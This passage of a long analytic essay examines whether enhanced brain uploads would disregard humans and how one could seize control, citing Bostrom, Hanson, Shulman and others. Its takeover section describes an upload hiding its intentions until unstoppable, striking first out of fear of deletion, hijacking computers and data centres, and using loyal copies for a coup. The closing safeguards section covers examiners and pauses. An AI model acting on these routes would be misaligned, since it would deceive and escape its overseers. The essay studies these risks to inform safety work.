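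Differences between ordinary people may not predict what radical enhancement would do. More intelligent students also differ from their classmates in upbringing, schooling and friends, so making one person more intelligent might not change her in the same way. In addition, every student in the experiments lived among equals, depended on other people and could suffer for treating them badly. An enhanced upload might have none of those constraints, and without them a pattern that holds among students could weaken or reverse.

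## Whether a vastly superior mind would disregard ordinary humans

An upload could harm ordinary people without looking down on them. It might want something incompatible with their survival, or fear what they could do to it. Philosophers have argued mostly about whether enhanced beings would have a higher moral status than everyone else, but settling that question would not establish how such beings would behave.

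At least four attitudes could lead an upload to harm people:

- **Contempt.** It thinks people are so inferior that their interests hardly matter.
- **Indifference.** It gives them no thought and harms them as a side effect, as a farmer who drains a marsh kills the frogs.
- **Conflict.** It may respect people, but it wants resources they are using or fears that they will switch it off.
- **Grievance.** It believes that people have wronged it and wants redress or revenge.

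An apology might make a resentful upload less hostile, but it would not matter to an indifferent one. A promise never to switch the upload off would remove one source of conflict, but it would not make a contemptuous upload respect humans more.

An upload that held people in contempt would not necessarily harm them. It might believe that people are inferior, it might be right, and it might hurt them, but none of these implies the others. For example, most parents correctly believe that their toddlers reason badly but look after them anyway, and soldiers have killed millions of people they knew to be their equals.

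### Could an upload outrank people morally?

A being has moral status if its interests matter in their own right. Most people think a sheep has some moral status and a person has more. If enhancement could raise an upload's moral status as far above a person's as a person's is above a sheep's, the upload might be right to rank people below itself.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubted that enhancement could give anyone a higher moral status than that of a person. In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), he treated personhood as a threshold. On the view he favoured, which goes back to Kant, a person is someone who can act for reasons and answer to others for what they do. Anyone who can do this has full moral status, and doing it better does not raise that status. People already differ greatly in how well they reason, but few would say that a brilliant judge has a stronger right to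 life than a neighbour who reasons poorly. By the same rule, an upload that reasoned a million times better than a human would have the same moral status as any other person.

Buchanan later explained that once someone crosses the threshold, others must reason with them instead of manipulating them, and need a special justification for coercing them. He could not see how more of the same ability would make a comparable difference.

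Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, replied that there could be another threshold above personhood. He borrowed the philosopher Thomas Douglas's distinction between a strong threshold, beyond which no improvement affects a being's status, and a weak one, beyond which moderate improvements make no difference but a very large one might. Agar compared this to a language school, where students in the intermediate Spanish class vary in ability but stay in the same class until they know enough to move up. If personhood is a weak threshold, everyone alive today could be equal and a radically enhanced upload could still have a higher moral status.

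Agar thought that ordinary people could not describe what would give an upload a higher moral status than persons, because anyone who really understood the higher kind of reasoning would be able to do it. He therefore argued indirectly, from the three levels of status that already exist: rocks have none, sentient animals have some, and persons have more. Because reasoning can keep improving without limit, he thought it unlikely that persons are at the top. He considered this argument stronger than the case for intelligent life elsewhere in the universe, which extrapolates from a single planet.

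Three levels (rocks, animals and persons) are still very few to extrapolate from, and each step up added a new kind of ability. Animals can feel, and persons can also answer for their actions. A mind that has the same abilities as persons, only much stronger, may not be a further step of this kind.

In *Still afraid of needy post-persons*, his reply to critics, Agar repeats that people could infer the higher status only from what cleverer beings would conclude about it. He would defer to such beings if they were sincere. But an upload would be judging its own case, and could be sincere but still biased.

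### Why higher status would be bad for everyone else

Agar argued that it would be wrong to create "post-persons", beings with a higher status than persons, even if they behaved perfectly. He assumed that they would treat people exactly as people deserved, but thought that people might deserve less once post-persons existed.

Most people accept that it can be right to sacrifice someone to prevent a catastrophe, but not to gain a benefit. For example, doctors may not kill a patient to advance medical research. Monkeys do not have this protection, and Agar suspected that people have it only because nothing has a higher moral status than they do. If something did, it might be entitled to experiment on people to cure its own diseases. People would also be the last to receive the cure, just as monkeys are the last to receive the Parkinson's treatments that researchers develop by experimenting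 on them.

The difference in status could be much smaller than this. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, imagined "supra-persons" whose minds surpass ours by more than ours surpass those of the cleverest animals. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that killing an innocent person is permissible only when necessary to save about 1,000 others from wrongful killing. He suggested that saving 950 or 900 might be enough if they were supra-persons, and that killing one supra-person might be justified only if it saved 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people.

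At a rate of 900 supra-persons saved for each person killed, a supra-person counts for about 1.1 people. If the rule scaled up, an upload could justify killing all eight billion people only if nothing else would save 7.2 trillion beings like itself. Higher status of this kind would not entitle it to treat people like livestock. Agar expected a larger gap, because the existing differences in moral status between rocks, animals and persons matter in all sorts of situations, not only in emergencies.

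In *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, Douglas (2013) argued that Buchanan's response to these worries fails. He had argued in a 2012 commentary that people have selfish reasons to reject the idea that something could have a higher moral status than they do, so their dislike of the idea is not evidence that it is false. He also pointed out that equal status would not guarantee equal treatment. An upload that could live for thousands of years might have far more to lose than an ordinary person, so someone who counted all interests equally might still save the upload first.

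Douglas also doubted that a gap in status would be bad from an impartial point of view, because the gap could exist only if something about the enhanced beings justified it. This may be correct, but it does not address Agar's concern about what would happen to the people with lower status.

*The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* considers a milder harm, exclusion from politics. Adults do not let children vote, and they run institutions that some disabled adults cannot understand. Enhanced beings might think they had a similar right to set up a political system too complicated for unenhanced people to take part in. An upload with some conscience left would find this much easier to justify than killing, and such a system would resemble the exclusion in Bostrom's original scenario.

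### The comparison with animals

The philosopher David DeGrazia argued that post-persons would be as justified in ranking themselves above people as people are in ranking themselves above animals. *Persons, post-persons and thresholds* replies that he gave no good reason to doubt the equality of all persons. It adds that his claims about how to weigh human interests against animal interests might not follow even if he were right about status.

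In *The Perils of Post-Persons*, Sparrow (2012) considered the most important question to be whether post-persons would be likely to sacrifice people, regardless of whether they would be justified. He was pessimistic because of how people treat animals. People abuse sentient animals on a huge scale even though the animals' suffering matters morally, and they exploit apes that have as good a claim to be persons as many humans do.

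People probably harm animals more out of indifference than contempt. McMahan points out that Americans slaughter billions of animals a year, most of them after long suffering, for the difference in pleasure between meals with meat and meals without. Few of the people eating those meals despise chickens, and most don't think about them. This supports the worry that a vastly superior mind would be indifferent to humans, because it shows that people with decent principles will tolerate enormous harm to weaker creatures when the harm is convenient. People also keep pets and protect some wild species, but an upload that treated humanity this way might pamper a few people and neglect the rest.

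The comparison fails in one important respect because people, unlike cows, can offer deals, testify about their treatment and organise strikes. They could explain what a plan would do to them, in a language the upload grew up speaking. Every upload would also remember being human, whereas a farmer has no experience of being a cow.

An upload might still not listen to ordinary humans. Sparrow suggested that post-persons could raise the standard for taking part in moral argument, much as adults do with children. Creatures that lived for 100,000 years might think people could not hold a thought long enough to reason properly. Speed could have a similar effect, because a one-minute answer would feel like five minutes to an upload running at five times human speed and almost 17 hours to one running at a thousand times human speed.

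Bargaining also requires something to offer. People could offer a great deal to an upload that needed their power stations and chip factories, but perhaps nothing to one that could build its own. Slavery and colonial conquest may be a closer comparison than farming, because the victims were persons who could argue and negotiate, and their rulers often mistreated them anyway. Resistance by enslaved people helped end slavery, but only after a very long time, and against slaveholders who depended on their labour.

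### What Warwick and de Garis actually wrote

The researchers Kevin Warwick and Hugo de Garis wrote memorably about superior minds looking down on people, but neither offered much evidence that this would happen.

Warwick, an engineer known for putting electronic implants in his own body, predicted in *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997) that machines would soon end human dominance. By the time of *Cyborg morals, cyborg values, cyborg ethics* (2003), he was writing about cyborgs, people whose nervous systems are joined to technology. The Irish Times' *Where man and machine will meet* quotes him asking, "why should augmented humans listen to what humans have to say?" Speaking as if he were one of the augmented, he saw no point in thinking that "we'll do a deal with the humans".

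In *Homo Technologicus* (2016), Warwick asks whether people with enhanced minds would regard everyone else as people now regard cows or chimpanzees. He also points out that the enhanced would make the decisions. The second point is more convincing because it does not require the enhanced to despise anyone.

Warwick's experiments do not test his prediction. In 2002 surgeons implanted 100 electrodes in a nerve in his arm. He used them to sense ultrasound, control a robotic hand over the internet and exchange signals with his wife's nervous system. The experiments showed that a person can learn to use new kinds of input, but they did not make him more intelligent or measure his attitude to people without implants.

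In *The Artilect War*, de Garis gives the main argument of the Terrans, his name for people who would oppose building hugely intelligent machines called artilects. They fear that artilects "may begin to see us as grossly inferior pests" and decide to wipe people out. His essay *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* also presents this as a Terran fear. The fear extends to upgraded humans, whom he calls Cyborgs, because the Terrans would see little difference between an advanced Cyborg and an artilect. De Garis described himself as "highly ambivalent" about building artilects, and his audiences usually split about evenly when he asked them to vote on it.

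In de Garis's scenario, the Terrans fear they will lose a war once artilects and Cyborgs become powerful enough, so they plan to strike first. The supporters of artilects foresee this and arm themselves, and billions of people die in the war that follows. De Garis reached that figure by extending a graph of deaths in major wars since Napoleon, which is a poor way to predict a war's death toll, but his account of why the Terrans would strike first is more plausible.

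### Fear of being switched off

An upload could face the same problem while people were still able to delete it. Each side might prefer peace but attack because it expected the other to.

Suppose the upload sees a 30 per cent chance that people will delete it if it waits, and a 10 per cent chance that it will die if it strikes first. A completely selfish upload would strike. One that cared about people would hold back if it considered harming them at least as bad as adding 20 percentage points to its own risk of death. If the chance of deletion rose to 60 per cent, it would have to consider harming them at least two and a half times as bad as that to hold back. Even a fairly kind upload could therefore attack if it thought deletion was likely enough.

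### What an upload might resent

*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes how a company might wrong an emulation while trying to make it safe. In the story, the company puts an emulation called Emma in virtual worlds and tricks her into believing she has escaped. When she makes a bad choice, the company erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tests her again. It also makes her feel stress or fear whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having such thoughts.

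The company also uses methods like those Shulman suggested. It repeatedly resets Emma to a productive state in which she believes she has just had a nap and a nice holiday, and it runs short-lived copies of her. One stage of testing lasts about ten million years for Emma but less than two years in the outside world.

Bradley and Saad argue that this treatment would be deeply wrong. They do not predict that Emma would take revenge, though she might understandably want to. An upload of a particular person could have even more to resent because, unlike Emma, who is a blend of thousands of brain scans, it would remember having a family, a body and legal rights. It might also discover how many damaged versions of itself a laboratory had deleted during an evolutionary search.

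Erasing her memories would hide these wrongs only until she found the records. She would then know that the people in charge had repeatedly deceived her, and would have little reason to trust their promises. Her grievance could turn into a conflict over safety, even if she did not want revenge.

Resentment is less worrying than indifference in one way, because an upload that resents unfair treatment still cares about fairness, at least towards itself. Its anger might also be limited to the people responsible. But it could blame biological humans in general if most of them had profited from uploads' work and denied that uploads could suffer.

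*3. Uploading* argues that uploads should have human rights, since they would have human desires and would hate being slaves as much as anyone. Each original person would keep one vote, shared among all their copies. This would stop people from winning elections by copying themselves, but it might create new resentment, because after twenty years apart a thousand copies would be quite different people, each with a thousandth of a vote.

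### When small differences matter

An upload could bear people no ill will, keep its original values, and still create a future they would hate. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explored this possibility in 2024, starting from Yudkowsky's claim that human values are fragile, meaning that a future that leaves out just one of them could be nearly worthless. For example, a powerful mind that valued happiness but did not object to repetition might make everyone relive the same perfect experience forever. Yudkowsky was worried about AI, but Carlsmith asked why the same argument would not apply between humans.

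People with different moral theories often agree in everyday life because everyday choices do not involve the extreme cases where those theories conflict. Carlsmith quoted Scott Alexander's comparison of the theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. The lines share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, then split, with one going to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

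Two people might agree on almost every practical question about reducing suffering, even if one wants as much happiness as possible and the other wants only to end suffering. With unlimited power, the first might fill the universe with blissful minds, and the second might leave it empty.

How much a small bias towards digital people matters depends partly on whether an upload sees diminishing returns in giving a group more resources. Suppose an upload is dividing resources between digital and biological people, and cares 1 per cent more about the digital ones. If it values every extra unit as much as the last, it will give digital people everything and let every biological person starve, because each unit does slightly more good when it goes to digital people. If it has the same bias but values each group's share logarithmically, so that extra resources matter less to a group that already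 has plenty, it will give digital people 50.2 per cent and biological people 49.8 per cent.

Most people's appetite for comfort levels off, but an upload that wanted to do as much good as possible might never think it had done enough. An idealist could therefore be more dangerous than someone who only wanted a pleasant life.

Carlsmith rejected the bleakest version of the argument. He thought that many people would create a far better future than a mind that cared only about paperclips, and would not kill everyone. He concluded that much of the danger comes from giving any one mind total power. People manage to live together partly because laws and rivals stop any of them from gaining such power, whatever they would do with it.

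One reader objected that if adding people with different values were bad for everyone else, population growth would be bad too. The reader thought people are better off in a world of eight billion than they would be in a world of 800 million, even though each has a smaller share of power. Another replied that a larger population benefits people because most of them care about each other to some extent, and that a world full of sociopaths would be a catastrophe. Population growth is also safer because no individual can overrule the rest, whereas an upload without rivals could.

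Another reader imagined a world where people want plenty of good food for themselves and do not care if others starve. They could still all agree to build an AI that feeds everyone, so people can be content with a future they do not control, as long as it includes them. But if one of them could seize the AI, that person would have no reason to keep feeding the others.

A better reply is that what one person wants often depends on what others want. If an upload wants her brother to have the life he would choose, then giving her more power should help him get it, even if she would choose a very different one for herself. The reader who suggested this was not sure that such concern would survive long reflection, but thought it plausibly could in the right person.

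### Reasons an upload might keep caring

Every upload would remember being human and know what pain and grief are like, which should make it harder to think of people as livestock. But adults remember being children and still make most decisions for children, and some people who escape poverty have little sympathy for the poor. Memory might leave an upload feeling protective towards people but too sure that it knew what was good for them.

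Family ties could give an uploaded mind a stronger reason to care about ordinary humans. According to *3. Uploading*, even dictators would want palaces, food and servants for their still-biological relatives. One of Carlsmith's readers mentioned a British lottery winner, notorious for squandering £9.7 million, as an example of what most people really want. Another reader pointed out that the man, who was 19 when he won, had also given £1 million each to his mother, his aunt and his sister.

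That kind of loyalty extends to few people, although it could protect others indirectly. An upload's sister would be miserable if her friends came to harm, and they have friends too. But after a century, nearly everyone the upload had known in its biological life would be dead or uploaded. If it ran at five times human speed, it would have experienced 500 years by then. It might love its sister's great-grandchildren or hardly know them.

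An upload's moral convictions could protect strangers and need not fade when its relatives die. Buchanan thought beings with much better morals might solve many human problems and would understand why people want to run their own lives. But a laboratory would probably improve an upload's research ability before its morals. *3. Uploading* warns that sharing human desires is very different from wanting what is best for other people, and that even a very moral person with superhuman abilities might become a meddling autocrat. Laboratory studies of power and attention to others have had results too mixed to show how likely that is.

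How much an upload would need to care about people to spare them depends on what it would have to give up. At first, that could be a lot. If one upload needs 25,000 chips that use about 700 watts each, a million copies would use 17.5 terawatts, close to the world's current energy use. The copies would compete with people for electricity and land.

Later, an upload could spare people while giving up very little. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an upload that could build in space could leave the planet alone and still have nearly all the solar system's energy. Even a faint wish for people to survive would then be enough, unless the upload still feared or resented them or wanted every last bit of energy for something else. An upload that had learned to preserve its goals could keep that wish indefinitely. Conflict over resources is therefore most likely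 while the upload still has to share the Earth with people, which is also when people have the best chance of stopping it.

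## How an enhanced upload could gain control

A hostile upload would start out on computers that other people power, repair and can switch off. To take control, it would need a large lead over everyone else, enough secrecy or speed to act before others could respond, and some way to act in the physical world. A single upload would struggle to meet all these conditions. A large group of loyal copies might manage it more easily. In a world of many competing uploads, biological humans could lose almost everything even if no one seized power.

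### What a takeover would require

An upload on current chips could not keep its existence secret. Its 25,000 chips would draw about 17.5 megawatts, as much as a small town, and somebody would be paying $50,000 an hour to run them. It could still hide its intentions by behaving well until nobody could stop it. An upload compressed to run on 15 chips would be much easier to hide, because anyone can rent that many for about $30 an hour.

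An upload could act in the physical world without robots. Sotala notes that an upload might legally count as the same person it was before uploading. It could then own property, run a company and hire people, most of whom would never need to know its plans. Bostrom expected a superintelligent upload to invent new technologies quickly, but it would still need someone to build the factories to produce them.

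An upload that killed most people would soon run out of electricity and spare parts unless machines could supply them without human labor. At first, wealth, political office or command of an army would be more useful to it than a weapon that could wipe people out. Dictators have taken over countries this way with ordinary human minds, but they needed many supporters, and none has taken over the world.

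### One upload pulls ahead

In Bostrom's scenario, one upload improves so suddenly that it leaves everyone else behind. Its lead depends on how fast it improves and how quickly others can copy the improvements. If its ability doubles at regular intervals and rivals match each improvement after a fixed delay, its ability is always 2^(delay ÷ doubling time) times theirs.

| Time for ability to double | Rivals 1 month behind | Rivals 6 months behind | Rivals 2 years behind |
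|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 1.01 times | 1.05 times | 1.2 times |
| 1 year | 1.06 times | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 1 month | 2 times | 64 times | 17 million times |

A seven-year doubling time means growth of about 10 per cent a year, so even a two-year head start gives only a small advantage. If progress accelerates, as in the explosive version of the feedback model, the same head start produces a lead that keeps growing.

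The delay depends partly on what rivals would have to steal. The running state of even a pruned upload is about two petabytes, which would take more than 18 days to send at 10 gigabits per second. A description of how to enhance an upload might fit in an email. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which is about a race between states to build superintelligent AI, warns that capable governments may be able to steal an AI model despite strict security. A description of an enhancement might be even easier for them to steal.

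Shulman expected that some improvements would be specific to the emulation they were developed on, which would favour that emulation's copies. Stealing the method for such an improvement would be useless to rivals unless they also stole the upload itself, and a hostile upload might welcome the chance to run on someone else's computers.

Bostrom's upload could also protect its lead by preventing other people from uploading. New scans might be relatively easy to block, because scanning a human brain in a reasonable time would take thousands of microscopes, which only a few manufacturers make. But the upload would also have to find every existing scan, and a finished 1.7-petabyte brain map would fit on about 70 large hard drives. Eckersley and Sandberg suggested that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start.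 They were less confident of this than of their view that emulation is safer if it comes sooner.

Rivals who could not catch up might attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage one another's most destabilising AI projects and might also attack pre-emptively. *The Manhattan Trap* reports that in one war game about a race to superintelligence, the countries that fell behind regularly went to war. An upload project would give rivals similar reasons to attack, and they might have months of warning while the scanning was under way. The upload would therefore need a lead large enough to survive an attack as well as win the research race.

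### A crowded economy of uploads

Hanson expects uploads to create a crowded economy with no single ruler, a view he developed in his 2016 book *The Age of Em* ("em" is short for brain emulation). Anyone who has uploaded a good worker can make as many copies of her as customers will pay for, and competitors can do the same with other workers. In Sotala's summary of Hanson's earlier work, copying continues until the wage a copy can earn falls to the cost of running it. Each copy would be poor, but together they would control a lot of wealth. Hanson also expects improvements to come gradually, which would give competitors time to match them.

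This economy could not start until uploads were much cheaper. On current chips, an hour of an upload's thinking costs about $10,000. That cost would have to fall 200-fold for an upload to compete with a person who earns $50 an hour, which would take about 15 years if it halved every two years. A compressed upload that cost $30 an hour could compete immediately. Ten years later, at the same rate of decline, its running costs, and probably its wages, would be below a dollar an hour.

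The typical upload in *The Age of Em* runs about a thousand times faster than a person, and most are short-lived copies made for one task. The economy might double every month, and the era might last only a year or two. The economist Bryan Caplan called the monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". Such growth would require very different hardware, because today's chips cannot exchange messages fast enough to run an upload at a thousand times human speed.

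Most biological humans could not earn a living in such an economy, so Hanson expects them to retire on their investments. If the economy doubled every month and investments kept pace, $1,000 would grow to about $4 million in a year. Someone with no savings could starve in the first few months. Charity would be cheap, however, because after a year a sum equal to the world's entire present income would be only 0.02 per cent of output. Prices might be a harder problem. Hanson has predicted cities so dense with uploads that most humans could not afford the rent, and uploads might also outbid people for farmland and electricity.

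Investments would protect people only if uploads respected their property. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, an opinion essay about Hanson's book, argues that clever uploads would find a way to take all the income from those investments. People would then die out unless the uploads chose to support them. Bostrom pointed out in 2004 that theft could happen openly, as in a coup, or through unfair laws that a powerful group had lobbied for.

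Hanson argues in his blog post *Shulman On Superorgs* that uploads would need property rights to stop other uploads from robbing or enslaving them. If the same courts protected everyone, uploads would have some reason not to undermine those courts by robbing humans. But a legislature can tax one group heavily without abolishing property rights, and biological humans might have little influence over it. To uploads running at a thousand times human speed, a parliament's week-long debate on a bill would feel like 19 years. They would probably want a faster government, and no unenhanced person could serve in one.

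A hostile upload would find it much harder to take over this world than the one Bostrom describes, because it would have millions of competitors with similar abilities. But biological humans could still lose their income, land and political power to uploads who wished them no harm.

### Losing human traits through competition

Competition could also remove the traits that might lead uploads to care about people. In Bostrom's scenario of "mindless outsourcers", neuroscientists learn to separate the abilities of uploaded minds into modules and connect modules from different minds. An upload might stop doing its own arithmetic because it can rent a better module, then rent one for language, and finally let an "executive-module" make its personal decisions. Uploads that preferred to do these things themselves would be less efficient, and over time their competitors would displace them.

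The blog post *ems evolve* (2017) describes how each step might look reasonable. An upload might give up a millionth of the features it cares about if this doubled the amount of the rest. It could repeat the trade, and eventually very little of the upload might be left.

The danger of this trade comes from competitors making it too. Each upload would then give up another small part of itself just to keep its share of the market, and this could continue indefinitely. Without such competition, an upload that started with one copy would have more copies than there are atoms in the observable universe after about 270 doublings, and it would have lost less than 0.03 per cent of itself.

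Uploads that gave up leisure and friendship to make more copies of themselves could become the majority even if very few did so at first. Suppose that one upload in a million makes this trade, and that its line of copies grows 10 per cent more than the others in each generation. Its descendants would be half the population after about 145 generations, which would take less than three years if a generation lasted a week. Bostrom argued that selection could act from the beginning even if everyone could copy themselves perfectly, because some people alive today would happily make such trades.

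Bostrom did not claim that this would happen. Modules might work well only with other modules tailored to them, in which case the most efficient bundle could be about the size of a human mind. Uploads with ordinary human interests might also become a shrinking share of the population without dying out. Their survival could be enough to protect biological humans if some of them still had influence. If none did, biological humans would have to bargain with systems that had kept only profitable traits.

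### Copies that act as one

Shulman described superorganisms, groups of copies willing to be deleted for a shared cause, and gave several reasons why copies might accept deletion. A superorganism would be as numerous as the uploads in Hanson's economy and as unified as Bostrom's despot.

Some people already hold views of personal identity that would make deleting a copy acceptable. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is continuity of memories and character. On this view, deleting a copy and replacing it with one saved the night before is no worse than forgetting a drunken evening. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies.

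Other people might accept deletion for a cause. Shulman suggested that a soldier willing to die for her country once might be willing to do it a hundred million times, if other copies could carry on her life's projects. Even a selfish upload, if it cared equally about the two people it was about to become, would have a reason to make them loyal to each other before they separated.

A commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that copies with the same values will still fight over who gets what if each believes that the individual comes first. Bostrom's egoistical upload would therefore have to change its copies' motives, and it might be reluctant to test that change on itself.

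Shulman thought operators could test a saved copy exhaustively, in staged situations and by inspecting its software, and then use it billions of times. They would replace each working copy with a fresh one before its loyalties could change. One trusted mind could then staff an army, a civil service and a police force, with perhaps one officer for every resident. In a country of ten million people, a police force that size would need 150 million chips, even with compressed uploads, and about as much electricity as a hundred large nuclear reactors produce. A smaller force could still be very powerful. Human rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and an army of tested copies could remove that check.

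A superorganism might also be harder to deter. Shulman imagined two nuclear powers, each able to destroy the other with a surprise attack but certain to lose 90 per cent of its own population in retaliation. That loss would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism might regard it as routine because it could replace the lost copies from storage. The example understates the loss, since the copies would need new chips and power stations, which would be slow to rebuild. Still, a group that did not mind its members' deaths would have less reason for restraint.

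Shulman also saw a peaceful route to a single world power, or singleton. Governments run by different superorganisms could send joint teams of copies to inspect each other's territory, regularly restore the inspectors to an earlier saved state so that they could not leak secrets, and gradually extend the arrangement to everyone. He concluded that superorganisms make a singleton with bad values more likely and unrestrained competition less likely.

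Hanson doubted that unity would spread so far. He argued that close loyalty in nature and in human society is common in small groups but much weaker in large ones. Copies that specialise in different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge them again. A group that keeps returning to one saved mind would therefore innovate less. He also thought that contracts could achieve most of Shulman's gains. An upload could agree before it was copied that each copy's life would end when it no longer earned enough to support itself.

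Hanson's argument is strong for ordinary business, but no court would enforce a contract to help overthrow the government. Plotters have to trust one another, and copies with tested loyalties could do that better than any human group. A small superorganism might therefore be unusually good at a coup even if it never dominated the economy. Its main weakness would be uniformity, since a trick or security flaw that defeated one copy would probably defeat them all.

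### Theft, sabotage and first strikes

In all three settings, an upload's strength depends on who controls the computers. That is why Eckersley and Sandberg thought the danger depended so much on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. If owners can protect their computing time, an ambitious upload has to buy more of it, so its earnings limit its growth. But the upload can expand as fast as it can break into computers if computing time is easy to steal.

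This also depends heavily on how much computing power the upload needs. In 2012 Sotala calculated that a digital mind needing only 10¹³ operations per second could run 12,000 copies of itself on hijacked personal computers. He assumed that personal computers would become a hundred times more powerful and that the mind could hack as well as the best malware writers of the time, whose largest networks had about 350,000 machines. The same network could run about 120 minds that needed 10¹⁵ operations per second, but it would have less than half the computing power needed for one detailed upload. A detailed upload would also think very slowly on such a network, because messages between people's homes take hundreds of times longer than a simulation step.

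A thief would do better to take over a large AI data centre. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could run four uploads, but its owners would soon notice that their own work had stopped.

Poor security would endanger uploads as well. An attacker who broke into their computers could delete them, copy them or take their processors, and the victims might never learn who was responsible. Uploads might live close together to reduce communication delays, and Scientific American's essay warns that a few large bombs could then kill nearly all of them. Each side could therefore gain a lot by striking first, and might mistake the other's defences for preparations to attack. Fast uploads might grow suspicious while they waited for human leaders to answer an offer.

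Eckersley and Sandberg also considered whether researchers should publish their methods, and leaned cautiously towards openness. They concluded that it would make emulation safer if computers can be kept secure, but could make it more dangerous if they can't. Publishing would shorten the delay before rivals caught up with a leading upload, but it would also give anyone who stole an upload the software needed to run it.

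Bostrom doubted that any war would be a simple contest between two sides. Some humane uploads might join the winning coalition and secure their future, perhaps by letting their allies scan their minds to prove they would stay loyal. Biological humans could not offer such proof, so they might be less attractive allies.

### What strong AI would change

AI systems that outperform people will probably exist by the time anyone can build an upload, so an upload would have to overtake them as well as everyone else. These systems could study its behaviour, look for intrusions and design countermeasures, and many of them could run on the chips needed for one upload. The upload would probably have its best chance of gaining power if it controlled such systems, whether through theft, through persuasion or because its owners gave them to it.

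*3. Uploading* goes further and argues that only AI could keep enhanced uploads in order. In its example, someone uploads early and raises their IQ to 1,000, but then faces an upload with Stalin's morals and an IQ of 10,000. It proposes a legal system run by AI that reliably wants what is good for people and is at least twice as intelligent as the cleverest upload. But if developers could not make this AI trustworthy, it might seize power itself and rule everyone, including the uploads.

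In Hanson's economy, strong AI would probably push uploads out of most jobs. An upload that cost $30 an hour could not compete with an AI system doing the same work for $3. Uploads would have the same problem as biological humans and might become their allies in defending pensions, property and voting rights. AI could also make outsourcing easier, since an upload could hand its arithmetic or its decisions to an AI system without waiting for anyone to extract modules from human brains.

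The argument about superorganisms applies to AI at least as well as to uploads. Shulman (2010) made the argument about intelligent software in general in a talk abstract, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. Developers can already run many copies of one AI model, so a would-be dictator with loyal AI systems could staff an army and a police force without finding a volunteer willing to die.

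## Safeguards, and whether brain emulation should be pursued

Each proposed safeguard covers only part of the danger. Careful selection of the people to be scanned could keep out someone cruel, but it would not prevent an upload's values from drifting later. Slow enhancement could limit that drift, but would fail if a rival refused to slow down. Supporters of brain emulation mostly accept that it is risky, but favour it because they expect AI built from scratch to be harder to make safe.

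### Choosing whom to upload

Screening candidates is the most direct defence against uploading a selfish or cruel person. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) argued that uploads would be much easier to screen than AI systems, because psychologists and psychiatrists already know something about diagnosing antisocial tendencies. He also expected the public to choose fairly well, since people who want to upload someone more ethical than themselves would outnumber those who want to upload someone less ethical.

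If 6 per cent of volunteers are dangerously ruthless, and a test rejects 90 per cent of them along with 20 per cent of everyone else, only about 0.8 per cent of those who pass will be ruthless. If the ruthless are good at hiding it and the test catches only half of them, the figure rises to 3.8 per cent. No test can show what a candidate would do with absolute power, and choosing a good candidate doesn't help if the upload is not a faithful copy.

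The selection of people to upload would probably get worse once uploading became a business. Eth conceded that in an economy like the one Hanson describes, employers would choose uploads for profit, and that this would probably outweigh any public preference for ethical people.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to part of Bostrom's 2014 book, suggested considering elephants to avoid human nature, saying they are intelligent but do not hunt or make war. Another commenter replied that elephants kill hundreds of people a year.

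### Uploading many people at once

A group of uploads might stop any one of them from taking over if they all stayed about equally capable. But a larger group is more likely to include somebody dangerous. If each upload has a 0.8 per cent chance of being ruthless, a group of 100 has a 55 per cent chance of including at least one who is. The others would have to contain the threat about 98.5 per cent of the time for the group to be safer than a single upload.

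The case for uploading a group rather than one person is stronger if screening works badly. If power or enhancement would corrupt 30 per cent of people, a group of 100 would almost certainly include some bad uploads. The group would still be safer than a single upload if the rest could contain the bad ones more than 70 per cent of the time.

These figures assume that the uploads go wrong independently. A mistake in the scanning method or the plasticity rules would affect all of them, and a hundred uploads who had all become a little less sympathetic might see no reason to restrain one another.

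Eth hoped that a well-coordinated group from diverse cultures would come close to what Yudkowsky calls "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. But such a group might not agree, or might agree on something that suits uploads and harms everyone else.

### Slowing down enhancement

Laboratories could let uploads run faster and make copies but ban changes to their brain structure. This would prevent drift caused by editing, but not drift caused by experience. A commenter on *Superintelligence 22*, another guide in the same series, supported such a ban on the grounds that brains evolved to withstand the problems animals meet, such as ageing and internal bleeding. The commenter argued that there was no selection pressure for brains to withstand digital edits.

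Bostrom also considered giving emulations the digital equivalent of drugs to adjust their motives, as a safeguard. *Superintelligence 22* argues that this is unlikely to be precise enough. A drug might make an upload calmer or more trusting, but it is hard to imagine one that helps it better understand what is good for people. Anyone who could design such a drug would probably already know how to specify human values for an AI.

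Long pauses between rounds of enhancement are meant to expose slow damage before the next change builds on it. If the damage takes three years of subjective experience to appear, an upload running at five times human speed would need about seven months per round to reveal it, and ten rounds would take six years. A rival running at the same speed that tested each version for only one subjective month would finish ten rounds in two months.

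A pause works only if everyone able to enhance an upload accepts it. If 20 laboratories each had a 95 per cent chance of keeping to an agreement, and decided independently, the chance that all of them would keep it would be 36 per cent. Inspections could improve those odds while uploads needed large data centres, but a compressed upload would be much easier to enhance in secret.

Unmodified copies of an upload could check the enhanced version for drift, but they offer little protection if the original person was bad. A copy of a selfish person might approve of a plan to seize power because it expected to benefit. Using unmodified copies of several different people as examiners would be safer. To make persuasion harder, a laboratory could show the examiners records of the enhanced upload's actions without letting them talk to it, and allow any one of them to restore the previous version. The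 enhanced upload might still guess which of its actions they would see.

### Restraining uploads by law

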